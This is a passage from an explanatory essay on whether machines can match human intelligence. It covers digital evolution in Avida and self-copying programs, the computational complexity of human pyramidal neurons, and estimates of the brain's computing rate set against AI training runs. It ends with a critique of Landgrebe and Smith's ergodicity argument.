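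The evolved programs took a less direct route. Lenski and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* (2003) lists every mutation in the lineage from the table. For the first 16 steps, the program could do no logic. At step 17, a blank changed into a *nand* instruction, two places before an input-output instruction that had appeared at step 5, and the program could do NAND. At step 20, another blank nearby became a second *nand*. The program lost NAND but gained OR-NOT, which earned twice the reward. It got NAND back two steps later, when an addition instruction changed into a third *nand*.

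The lineage continued this way, several times losing one function as it gained a more valuable one, and later evolving the lost function again. By step 100 it could do every function except XOR and EQU. At step 110, a mutation removed the program's ability to do NAND and halved its fitness, which is its expected rate of reproduction. Only two programs ever had this version of the code. But in the next step an input-output instruction changed into one that copies a number onto a stack, and the resulting program could do EQU. Its fitness was eight times its parent's, because gaining EQU multiplied it by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4.

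When the researchers reversed the mutation from step 110, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step had been necessary in that program. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it, mostly by less than 3%. Lenski and colleagues also replaced each instruction with a blank and found that EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and 27 had evolved since the ancestor. All but one of the 27 were in place before any program in the lineage could do EQU.

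Other populations took between 51 and 721 steps, and their programs needed a median of 28 instructions for EQU. No simpler function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the programs whose offspring first performed EQU. In further runs, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when they rewarded every function.

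But when they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations. These populations had more chances to evolve it than the others, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. Each population produced about 21.5 million different programs, for a total of more than a billion.

### Did the rewards contain the answer?

Three advocates of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, take that result as evidence against the experiment. Dembski (2009), in *Deconstructing Avida*, presents a paper he wrote with Winston Ewert and Robert Marks, which argues that the rewards for simpler functions were a staircase that the programmers had built to EQU. They measure such help as *active information*. If a blind search succeeds with probability $p$ and the assisted search with probability $q$, the active information is

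$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p},$$

so each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit. In Marks, Dembski and Ewert's *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017), they argue that evolution creates no information and only draws on what the programmer supplied. They compare Avida to a pinball machine, where the ball takes a different path each time but nearly always ends up in the same hole.

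Their argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no search method beats blind guessing when averaged over all possible problems. In most of those problems, scores are scattered at random, so finding a good solution doesn't help find a better one. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), a post on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb, the biologist Joe Felsenstein accepts the theorems but denies that they point to a designer. He argues that selection does much better than guessing once organisms reproduce at different rates depending on their genes. Ordinary physics helps further, he adds, because many genes interact only weakly, so a small genetic change usually has a small effect.

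The rewards also contained much less information than the answer. As in Ashby's amplifier, they specified which outputs counted as correct but not how to produce them. There are only 16 functions of two binary digits, so picking out EQU takes 4 bits, while writing out the 35 instructions that the lineage used takes about 165. The search didn't have to supply all 165 bits, because a vast number of other programs would have worked as well. According to Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), the 23 successful populations found 23 different programs, none of which was the one the researchers had written.

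The same post quotes a better objection from Ewert, who says that Avida's developers chose a function they expected to be evolvable. They therefore assumed that useful intermediate steps exist, when the question is whether they exist in nature. Lenski and colleagues had already argued that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that their experiment tested this by removing them. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but Ewert is right that no result from Avida can show which steps were available to animals. That evidence has to come from biology, such as the synapse proteins in single-celled organisms.

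Avida supports the claim that, where useful intermediate steps exist, mutation and selection can build a function that depends on dozens of parts without anyone designing it, even when some of the steps are harmful. It provides no evidence that such steps lead all the way to intelligence. EQU only compares two strings of digits, and the researchers' own program for it was shorter than most of the evolved ones.

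The staircase objection supports the maker claim even less. Engineers can reward intermediate steps, and if this produces a program they could not have written, they have still built it. Ewert, Dembski and Marks also report that a simpler search method, using the same rewards, reached EQU with far less computation than Avida. That method also keeps the changes that help, so it is another example of selection building a complex function.

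The size of the rewards is a more practical limitation. Even the smallest one doubled a program's rate of reproduction, an enormous advantage by biological standards. Nelson and Sanford (2011) repeated the experiment with smaller rewards in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*. When each function increased the reproduction rate by about 20%, only half of the functions evolved. At 7.5% or less, no new functions evolved, and programs lost the ones they already had.

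The high mutation rate probably explains much of this. Nelson and Sanford used programs of 100 instructions with 0.85 mutations per copy. At that rate, a function that depends on nine instructions mutates in about 7% of copies, which cancels most of a 7.5% advantage. Bacteria copy their DNA far more accurately, and Nelson and Sanford cite a bacterial mutation with an advantage of only 1.4% that spread through nearly the whole population in 2,000 generations. Their threshold therefore applies to Avida at these settings, not to selection in general.

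### Self-copying programs from random code

Lenski and colleagues had to write Avida's first program by hand, so their experiment doesn't explain where self-copying comes from. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random code instead. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a simple language, where only 10 of the 256 byte values are instructions. The instructions can move along a string, change a byte, copy a byte to another place or repeat a section of code.

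In each round, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, and ran the result as one program for a limited time. It then separated the two halves and put them back. A string could overwrite itself or its partner, but no score or reward favoured any string over another. If a string copied itself onto its partner, there were two copies of it in the next round.

To find out when this happened, the researchers compressed the whole soup. Random bytes hardly compress, whereas a soup full of near-identical programs shrinks to a small fraction of its size. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The proportion was about the same without random mutation. When the runs were stopped after 128 rounds, self-copiers had taken over in only 3 in 1,000, which suggests that few of the successful programs were there from the beginning. The researchers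 concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another, not by chance.

In July 2026, a team that included two of the same researchers revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The earlier method could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over. Their direct test runs a program against random partners for five generations and checks how much of it survives. By this test, the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared, while drawing strings at random took 29 million. But random drawing took only 450,000 when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, and 94,000 with one further adjustment.

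So interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find self-copiers, though self-copiers cannot spread without it. Knierim and colleagues also checked whether self-copiers built up gradually from smaller copied pieces, as EQU did from simpler functions. When they kept such pieces from joining, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

A program that copies itself differs from one that performs EQU mostly in length. Roughly one random string in 29 million in this language copies itself, which is about as likely as calling 25 coin tosses correctly in a row, so a computer can find one by random search. Over a billion random attempts never produced EQU, which needed intermediate steps.

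Whether self-copiers emerge from random code depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also got them in code for the Z80, a real processor, where versions that used a faster copying instruction later replaced the early ones. They got none in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, but none emerged in a modified version that needed only 25 bytes either. All these self-copiers copy themselves directly and, unlike von Neumann's constructor, can't build whatever a tape describes.

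### Why digital evolution stalls

In Avida progress is fast at first and then stops. Nelson and Sanford ran 30 populations with the usual large rewards, and after 10,000 generations average fitness was about 20 million times the ancestor's. But it levelled off as the nine functions spread. A program that can do all nine has its processor time multiplied by

$$2^{1+1+2+2+3+3+4+4+5} = 2^{25} \approx 33.6 \text{ million,}$$

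and after that it can improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

Most other systems of this kind have the same problem. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which a burst of adaptation ends when the population settles on a solution that no small change improves. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) likewise reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Life on Earth, by contrast, has kept producing new forms for billions of years, which researchers call *open-ended evolution*. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) acknowledges that they have not agreed on a definition. Open-ended evolution is also hard to measure. *TerraLingua* (2026) notes that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what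 to look for, while a truly open-ended system would produce kinds of novelty that nobody had anticipated.

Marks, Dembski and Ewert regard the plateau as unavoidable. They cite Basener's ceiling, the principle that every evolutionary search on a computer eventually can no longer improve. A program that evolves antennas, they say, will never go on to learn chess. Any fixed score on a finite machine does have a maximum, but the principle doesn't imply that the maximum is low. A chess program could overtake every human player before it stops improving. And when a system has mastered one task, its engineers can give it another.

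An unchanging list of tasks is probably a large part of the problem. In nature, organisms are part of one another's environment, so an improvement in a predator creates a new problem for its prey. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes* lists such ecological interactions among the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution, along with organisation at several levels and a very large space of possible forms. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a food chain in which programs live on one another's outputs, but nobody has yet shown that this would keep evolution going indefinitely.

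Scale may matter too. An Avida run of the usual length produces about 57 million programs, a tiny fraction of the number of insects alive at any moment. A bigger run might produce more ways of doing EQU, but there would still be only nine functions to find.

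## The complexity of human neurons and the computing capacity of the brain

The cases so far mainly concern the maker claim. The replication claim depends partly on how much complexity a machine would have to reproduce. People usually measure that complexity by counting the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which treats each neuron as one simple part. Neuroscientists now have good evidence that a neuron is considerably more complex, and this is probably the best argument that the brain is too complex to match.

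### How one neuron can do more than add

A single artificial unit that fires when its multiplied inputs add up to a threshold $\theta$ or more cannot compute XOR, which requires it to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. It has to stay silent when both inputs are off, so $\theta > 0$. It has to fire for either input alone, so both multipliers must be at least $\theta$. But then

$$w_1 + w_2 \ge 2\theta > \theta,$$

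and the unit also fires when both inputs are on. An artificial network gets around this by using several units in more than one layer.

The most common neurons in the human cortex are pyramidal neurons, named for the shape of their cell bodies. Each one receives signals at thousands of synapses on its dendrites. A signal lets electric current into the dendrite, and the current spreads towards the cell body, fading on the way. If enough current arrives to raise the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, or *spike*, which travels to other neurons. If the currents simply added up, the neuron would be much like the artificial unit.

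Receptors of a type called NMDA receptors prevent this simple addition. Other receptors open whenever the right signalling molecule reaches them. An NMDA receptor also needs a raised voltage in the membrane around it, because at the resting voltage magnesium ions block its channel. The simulations in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* use a standard formula for the unblocked fraction at a voltage of $V$ millivolts:

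$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma V}/3.57}.$$

With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.08, NMDA receptors can have about 1% of their full effect at the resting voltage of around −70 millivolts, 13% at −40 and 42% at −20. Current through some receptors raises the voltage, which unblocks others, which raises it further. Enough synapses active together on one branch can therefore set off a surge called an NMDA spike, while the same number scattered over the whole neuron might have only a modest effect. In one simulated branch of a human neuron, the response began to rise steeply at about 35 simultaneous signals.

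The effect of a synapse depends on its position and on the activity of neighbouring synapses. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human neurons in which some branches act as AND gates, responding strongly only when their inputs arrive together. The large dendrite at the top of the cell can perform something like XOR, because it fires for either of two inputs but not for both. Models suggest that a human neuron can produce about 25 simultaneous NMDA spikes that don't interfere with one another, compared with about 14 in a rat neuron. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes the number of such spikes as a measure of a neuron's functional complexity.

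### Imitating a neuron with an artificial network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured a neuron's functional complexity by looking for an artificial network that could imitate it. They started with the simplest textbook model of a neuron, which adds its inputs, leaks a little charge and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted this model's spikes almost perfectly.

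Researchers fed random signals to a detailed model of a rat pyramidal neuron, with 12 kinds of ion channel and its full tree of dendrites, and trained networks to predict whether it would fire in each millisecond. A good fit took a network seven layers deep with 128 units in each layer. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a single layer of 128 units did just as well, so those receptors accounted for most of the extra depth.

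One cortical neuron is therefore equivalent to 600 to 900 simple artificial units, according to *In the Spotlight* from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the three work. At that rate, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would equal about 10 to 14 trillion units.

But Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their measure was only an upper bound, because their search might have missed a much smaller network. In 2023, *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, by Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, presented such a network, designed to work more like a dendrite. It sums neighbouring inputs into branches, combines the branches in a nonlinear way and stores the results in memory values that fade at different speeds. It needed about 8,000 parameters to predict the same rat neuron's spikes to the same standard, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. Even a general-purpose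 network with memory, of a type dating from the 1990s, needed only 266,000.

The neuron was the same in every case, so the first network needed most of its 10 million parameters because it was poorly suited to the task. The neuron is still more complex than a simple switch. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions required between 10 and 20 memory values, far more than simple neuron models have, and that the predictions got much worse without the nonlinear step.

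### Human and rat neurons

In July 2026, a team led by Idan Segev and Michael London published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version of the paper is titled *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and their colleagues modelled 12 neurons from each species, three from each of four levels of the cortex. This time the artificial network had three layers of 128 units for every neuron.

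Their measure of accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't. The AUC is the chance that the network gave the first a higher probability of firing, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The Functional Complexity Index turns this into a number that rises as the predictions get worse:

$$\text{FCI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big).$$

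The functional complexity index (FCI) is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. The two groups did not overlap in the data released with the paper (*FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face), where the lowest human neuron scored 0.31 and the highest rat neuron scored 0.25.

Turning the averages back into AUCs gives about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons. The shortfall from perfect prediction was therefore about twice as large for the human ones. That is a clear difference, but the same modest network reached an AUC above 0.99 on every neuron of both species. (It could still miss a fair number of spikes, because the neurons fired in only about one millisecond in a thousand.)

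Size explains part of the difference. The total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in scores, while the number of forking branches accounted for only 29%. Synapses also contributed, since giving the human neurons rat synapses narrowed the gap between the species but did not close it. Human synapses have more NMDA receptors, and in these models the receptors also respond more steeply to voltage, but neither property had much effect without the other.

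These results come from simulations of single cells under random input, not from recordings of people thinking. Dolan (2026) notes in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* that the models also leave out some of the ion channels in real dendrites, because nobody has measured them well enough in human cells. One of the study's main explanations is also disputed. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human pyramidal neurons produce NMDA spikes less readily than rodent ones, which they attribute to human dendrites being wider.

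The choice of species also limits the conclusion. The university's announcement, Steigman's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", but the only other mammal in the study was the rat. Because the study included no monkeys or apes, it can't show whether complex neurons are part of what separates people from chimpanzees.

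Experiments on living brain tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours also find differences between human and rodent neurons. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these findings. Human cortical neurons had an average maximum firing rate of 338 times a second, compared with 215 for mouse neurons. The firing of human neurons followed small input rhythms of up to 1,000 cycles a second, while mouse neurons responded little above 100 to 200. A typical human pyramidal neuron in the upper cortex has about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, twice as much as a rodent's.

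The longer dendrites may affect whole networks. In *Of mice and men*, Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025) built computer models of small pieces of human and mouse cortex and looked for groups in which every neuron connects to every other. The largest groups had 13 neurons in the human model and 10 in the mouse model, although the human neurons were much further apart. The connections were a random selection of the places where neurons came close enough to touch, so the model shows which networks the neurons' shapes allow, but not how real brains are wired.

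*What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes a method for setting the strengths and positions of synapses on a simulated rat neuron, using the same kind of calculus that engineers use to train artificial networks. The simulated neuron learned to classify images and sounds. It could also tell whether an odd or even number of ten inputs were on, which no single artificial unit can do. It is unknown whether neurons in a living brain do anything similar, since the brain has no known way of setting its synapses like this.

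### A cubic millimetre of cortex

The most detailed map of human brain tissue gives a sense of how much there would be to replicate. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) maps about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed to reach diseased tissue underneath. The sample is half the size of a grain of rice and contains some 57,000 cells. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 glia, which support the neurons, and 150 million synapses. The data take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

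In 2026, some people argued that because it takes 1.4 million gigabytes to describe a speck of brain, an AI company whose entire model fits into about a thousand gigabytes cannot be anywhere near matching a brain. The whole brain is more than a million times larger than that speck, so describing it at the same rate would take over a trillion gigabytes.

The 1.4 petabytes of data on human cortex are mostly images. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) describes photographing thin slices through an electron microscope at a resolution of four nanometres. One square millimetre at that resolution has 62.5 billion pixels, and a cubic millimetre of anything, cut into enough slices, has more than a thousand trillion, so a cubic millimetre of liver would need about as much storage. *On human nanoscale synaptome* mentions a similar map of a cubic millimetre of mouse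 cortex, made from 26,500 slices, which took up more than two petabytes. That is more than the human map, so storage size doesn't measure how hard a brain is to match.

The mouse also comes out ahead if one counts parts. Kanari and colleagues put the density of neurons at about 137,600 per cubic millimetre in the mouse cortex and 25,700 in the human, with 2.7 billion synapses against 1.2 billion. (Their human figure for synapses is nearly eight times the number in the mapped sample. Counts of the brain's synapses are still that uncertain.)

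A description of the sample's wiring would be far smaller than the pictures. Suppose a list names the two neurons that meet at each synapse, at the same 36 bits per neuron as in the comparison with the genome. The list needs

$$1.5\times10^{8} \times 72 = 1.08\times10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 1.35 \text{ gigabytes,}$$

about a millionth of the size of the images. It leaves out how strong each synapse is and where it sits on the dendrite, which the NMDA receptors make important. Allowing a generous 1,000 bits per synapse for everything raises the total to about 19 gigabytes.

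Getting that list right is much harder than storing it. Software traced the neurons through the slices, and by 2021 people had checked 104 cells. *On human nanoscale synaptome* cites an estimate that checking the connections in part of a fruit fly's brain, at 1,000 per person per day, would have taken more than 230 working years. At the same pace, the 150 million synapses in the human sample would take about 600 working years. Even a perfect map would show dead tissue, with no record of the signals that once passed through it. These are serious problems for emulating a particular brain, but training an artificial network doesn't require the map.

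### Estimating the brain's computing rate

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain refers to the speed of a computer that could do the same work. Researchers have estimated this speed in three main ways, each based on a different definition of that work.

One method counts the signals that arrive at synapses and assigns each of them a few arithmetic operations. Joseph Carlsmith used it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. He took $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ such signals per second across the brain and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives

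$$10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s.}$$

After comparing this with other methods, he thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

Another method adds up the computing needed to simulate every neuron. The result depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimates that the most detailed neuron models need about ten million times as much computing as the very simple ones. Shulman and Bostrom used these estimates to work out how much computing a rerun of evolution would take.

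The networks that imitate neurons give two further estimates. A network that makes a prediction every millisecond uses each parameter about a thousand times a second, with one multiplication and one addition each time. A network with ten million parameters therefore requires about $2\times10^{10}$ FLOP/s per neuron, and one with 8,000 parameters requires about $1.6\times10^{7}$. These figures make sense only for the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, because most of the brain's other neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with very few synapses.

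The third method starts from a task that both brains and computers can do. In 1998 Hans Moravec looked at the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement before signals reach the brain. He estimated that a robot's vision program needed a billion instructions a second to do the same. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the two figures to get $10^{14}$ instructions a second. His estimate assumes that the brain does about as much computation per gram as the retina, and that the retina detects only edges and movement, though biologists have since found that it does more.

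| Method | Assumption | Rate for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a task | Moravec's retina, scaled up 100,000 times | $10^{14}$ |
| Signals at synapses | 1 to 100 FLOP per signal | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 FLOP/s for each of 86 billion | $10^{14}$ |
| Realistic electrical neurons | 1.2 million FLOP/s for each | $10^{17}$ |
| Most detailed neurons | up to 12 billion FLOP/s for each | $10^{21}$ |
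| Imitation with 10 million parameters | cortex only | $3\times10^{20}$ |
| Imitation with 8,000 parameters | cortex only | $3\times10^{17}$ |

The more recent range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) is near the middle of the table, which spans a factor of a hundred million. Better measurements of the brain would narrow that span only somewhat. The high figures are estimates of the computation needed to reproduce what neurons physically do, while Moravec's is an estimate of the computation needed to get a similar result by other means. The two imitation figures also differ by a factor of more than a thousand for the same neuron, so the high estimates may fall further as people find better ways to imitate neurons.

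### Training runs, parameters and synapses

Take Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s as an example. Thirty years is about $9.5\times10^{8}$ seconds, so a brain that computes at this rate from birth to the age of thirty performs

$$10^{15} \times 9.5\times10^{8} \approx 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Models with published parameters, called open-weight models, make it possible to work out the same quantity for a machine. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. It is divided into many parts and uses only 32 billion parameters for any one word or word fragment. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter in use for each fragment, 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out the adjustments. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion fragments, so the run took about

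$$6 \times 3.2\times10^{10} \times 1.55\times10^{13} \approx 3\times10^{24} \text{ FLOP,}$$

or three times the brain's total.

The largest training runs use far more computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, also released in July 2025. That is about 500 times the total for the thirty-year-old brain. Developers of the leading models seldom publish how much computation they use, but Epoch AI had found that the amount used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of 2026 used around $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP, or 2,000 times the brain's total.

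The comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. At $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, the brain would perform about $10^{26}$ FLOP in thirty years, which the largest training runs exceed. At $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, it would perform about $10^{30}$, hundreds of times more than any training run. But equal amounts of computing don't necessarily produce equal abilities. Models that have proved famous theorems still miscount coffee mugs in a picture, and they need thousands of times as many words as a child does to learn a language. The brain starts with what evolution has built into it, and it may also have a better way of learning.

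Counting parts seems to favour the brain. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which is 1% of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 0.1% if higher estimates are right. This comparison treats one parameter as equal to one synapse, but there are good reasons to think a synapse could be equivalent to more or less than one parameter.

A synapse can do more than a parameter because its strength changes from one moment to the next, its effect fades over time, and it interacts with its neighbours on the dendrite. The smaller imitation network could be used to estimate roughly how many parameters correspond to one synapse. It had about 8,000 parameters for a neuron with 1,278 inputs, or about six per input. At that ratio, 100 trillion synapses would correspond to about 600 trillion parameters.

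But that probably overstates the brain's side of the comparison, because most of those six parameters describe how a neuron of this type combines its inputs, and other neurons of the same type presumably combine theirs similarly. Beniaguev and colleagues describe a neuron as a small network in which learning changes only the strengths of the input synapses, while the layers behind them stay fixed. A computer could store one description of those layers and use it for millions of cells. The complexity of single neurons therefore adds a lot to the computation needed to run a simulated brain, but much less to the information that someone would have to supply.

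Artificial networks also reuse parameters in ways the brain can't. A program can detect vertical edges by applying the same 25 parameters to a million different 25-pixel patches of a picture. A brain that looks for edges in all those patches at once needs a separate detector for each, which requires 25 million synapses. A language model likewise applies the same parameters to every word in a text.

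Parameters and synapses also differ in precision. Computers usually store a parameter in 8 or 16 bits. In a 2015 study of synapse sizes in a rat's hippocampus, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that one synapse can hold about 4.7 bits, enough for 26 distinguishable strengths. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so the ratio of parameters to synapses is a poor measure of how far machines are from human capability.

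### Imitating a neuron and doing its job

The replication claim needs more than complicated neurons. It also has to assume that a machine can get the brain's results only by reproducing what its neurons do. A pocket calculator shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose its chip has 5,000 transistors and takes a hundredth of a second to multiply two numbers. An engineer could simulate the chip by recalculating the state of every transistor each nanosecond. At 100 operations per transistor, one multiplication would cost

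$$5{,}000 \times 10^{7} \times 100 = 5\times10^{12} \text{ operations.}$$

A computer can multiply two numbers directly in one operation. Simulating a calculator doing the same multiplication takes five trillion times as many operations, because the simulation reproduces all the physical activity by which the calculator reaches its answer, and that detail isn't needed to get the answer.

Closely imitating the simulated rat neuron that solved the odd-or-even problem takes thousands of parameters even with the best design, but a network of ten simple units and an output can solve the same problem with 121. The first unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output adds the results with alternating signs. If three inputs are on, the first three units fire and the output is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$, for odd. If four are on, it is $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 =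 0$, for even.

Cochlear implants already replace a complicated part of the nervous system with something much simpler. About 3,500 sensory cells in the inner ear send most sound information to the brain, and an implant does their job by stimulating the auditory nerve with about 20 electrodes. With an implant, many people who lost their hearing as adults can hold a conversation, at least in a quiet room. Music often sounds bad, so the simpler device does lose something. The patient's brain also has to spend months learning to interpret the new signals.

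A defender of the replication claim can fairly object to plans for simplifying a brain one neuron at a time. Nobody knows what most neurons contribute to thought in the way that everybody knows what a calculator is for, and an engineer who doesn't know which features of a neuron matter can't safely leave any out. But engineers who train a network don't need to know what any neuron contributes. They specify the result they want, as Ashby's designer specifies checkmate, and training adjusts the network until it produces that result. This has worked for chess and for much of mathematics without copying any neurons.

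Thought also probably doesn't depend on the exact output of each neuron. If only one in five signals that arrive at a synapse has any effect, the same input will produce somewhat different spikes each time, and the brain must be able to cope with that variation. The argument is weaker for people than for rats, because some human synapses have several times as many sites for releasing signalling molecules and are probably more reliable. Still, a machine presumably doesn't need to reproduce a neuron's response to an input more exactly than the neuron itself can repeat it.

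Complicated units could be useful in machines. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from artificial neurons of adjustable complexity to find the best way to divide a fixed number of parameters. The networks were best at predicting the next character in Wikipedia articles when they fell between the extremes of many very simple neurons and a few very complicated ones. With four times as many parameters, the best network had 1,024 neurons instead of 512, and each neuron had 25 memory values instead of 15. Today's AI systems may therefore be using units that are too simple. But adding more neurons of a fixed complexity also kept improving the results, so engineers can make up for at least some of the difference by using more simple units.

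## Two arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Imitating a brain neuron by neuron may take a great deal of computation, but that alone doesn't make human-level AI impossible. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that it is. Landgrebe and Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, argue that nobody will ever write the necessary program, because intelligence comes from a kind of system that mathematics can't model. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a suitable program could exist. They argue that engineers can't find it by training on human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of computation.

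### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. In outline, their argument has five premises:

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Software can emulate a system only if somebody has a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
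4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

According to this argument, if all five claims are true, AGI is impossible in the same strict sense as a perpetual motion machine. The conclusion is meant to cover every kind of AI software that anyone might invent, and even machines with the general cognitive abilities of a crow.

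Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a narrower sense than usual, in which having many parts isn't enough. A complex system in their sense evolves, never settles into equilibrium, responds differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they stress that their objection doesn't depend on computing speed. They argue that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so without an adequate model no amount of computation will reproduce what the system does. They describe their position as a version of strict materialism, in which the mind is entirely physical.

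### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The 2026 paper bases the fourth premise on a property called *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible examples at once. For a quantity $X(t)$ that varies over time,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

The left side is the average over time in a single case, and the right side is the average over all cases. Throws of a fair die are ergodic because one die thrown 6,000 times and 6,000 dice each thrown once will both average about 3.5.

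Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

$$\tfrac12(1.5) + \tfrac12(0.6) = 1.05,$$

which suggests growth of 5% a round. But over many rounds a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and one of each multiplies wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. The typical multiplier per round is therefore

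$$\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949,$$

a loss of about 5%.

Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, although three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead.

Training reduces a neural network's average error on a set of examples. This average reliably predicts the network's error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate, and success in training does not guarantee success on future cases.

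The gamble illustrates ergodicity well, but it also shows that a non-ergodic process can be very easy to model. One sentence describes the gamble completely. Anyone who watched a few dozen rounds could work out both multipliers, see that staking everything is a mistake, and even find a way to profit. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round typically gains about 0.6% a round, because $\sqrt{1.125 \times 0.9} \approx 1.006$.

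Landgrebe and Smith respond that the example is too simple to generalise from, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. But then the obstacle is the lack of patterns rather than non-ergodicity, and human life is full of patterns. People stop at red lights and speak in sentences that mostly follow the rules of grammar. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models can produce mostly correct syntax.

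A process can also be non-ergodic without changing. Suppose someone picks one of two trick coins, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the chosen coin always gives the same result, while the average over both coins is half heads. Yet the process never changes, and a single toss is enough to predict all the others.

Training data differ from the situations a machine will face later, so the usual guarantees of success don't hold. That doesn't prove the machine will fail. Someone who learned to drive in one town can usually drive in another, even without such a guarantee.

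### Universal approximation and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

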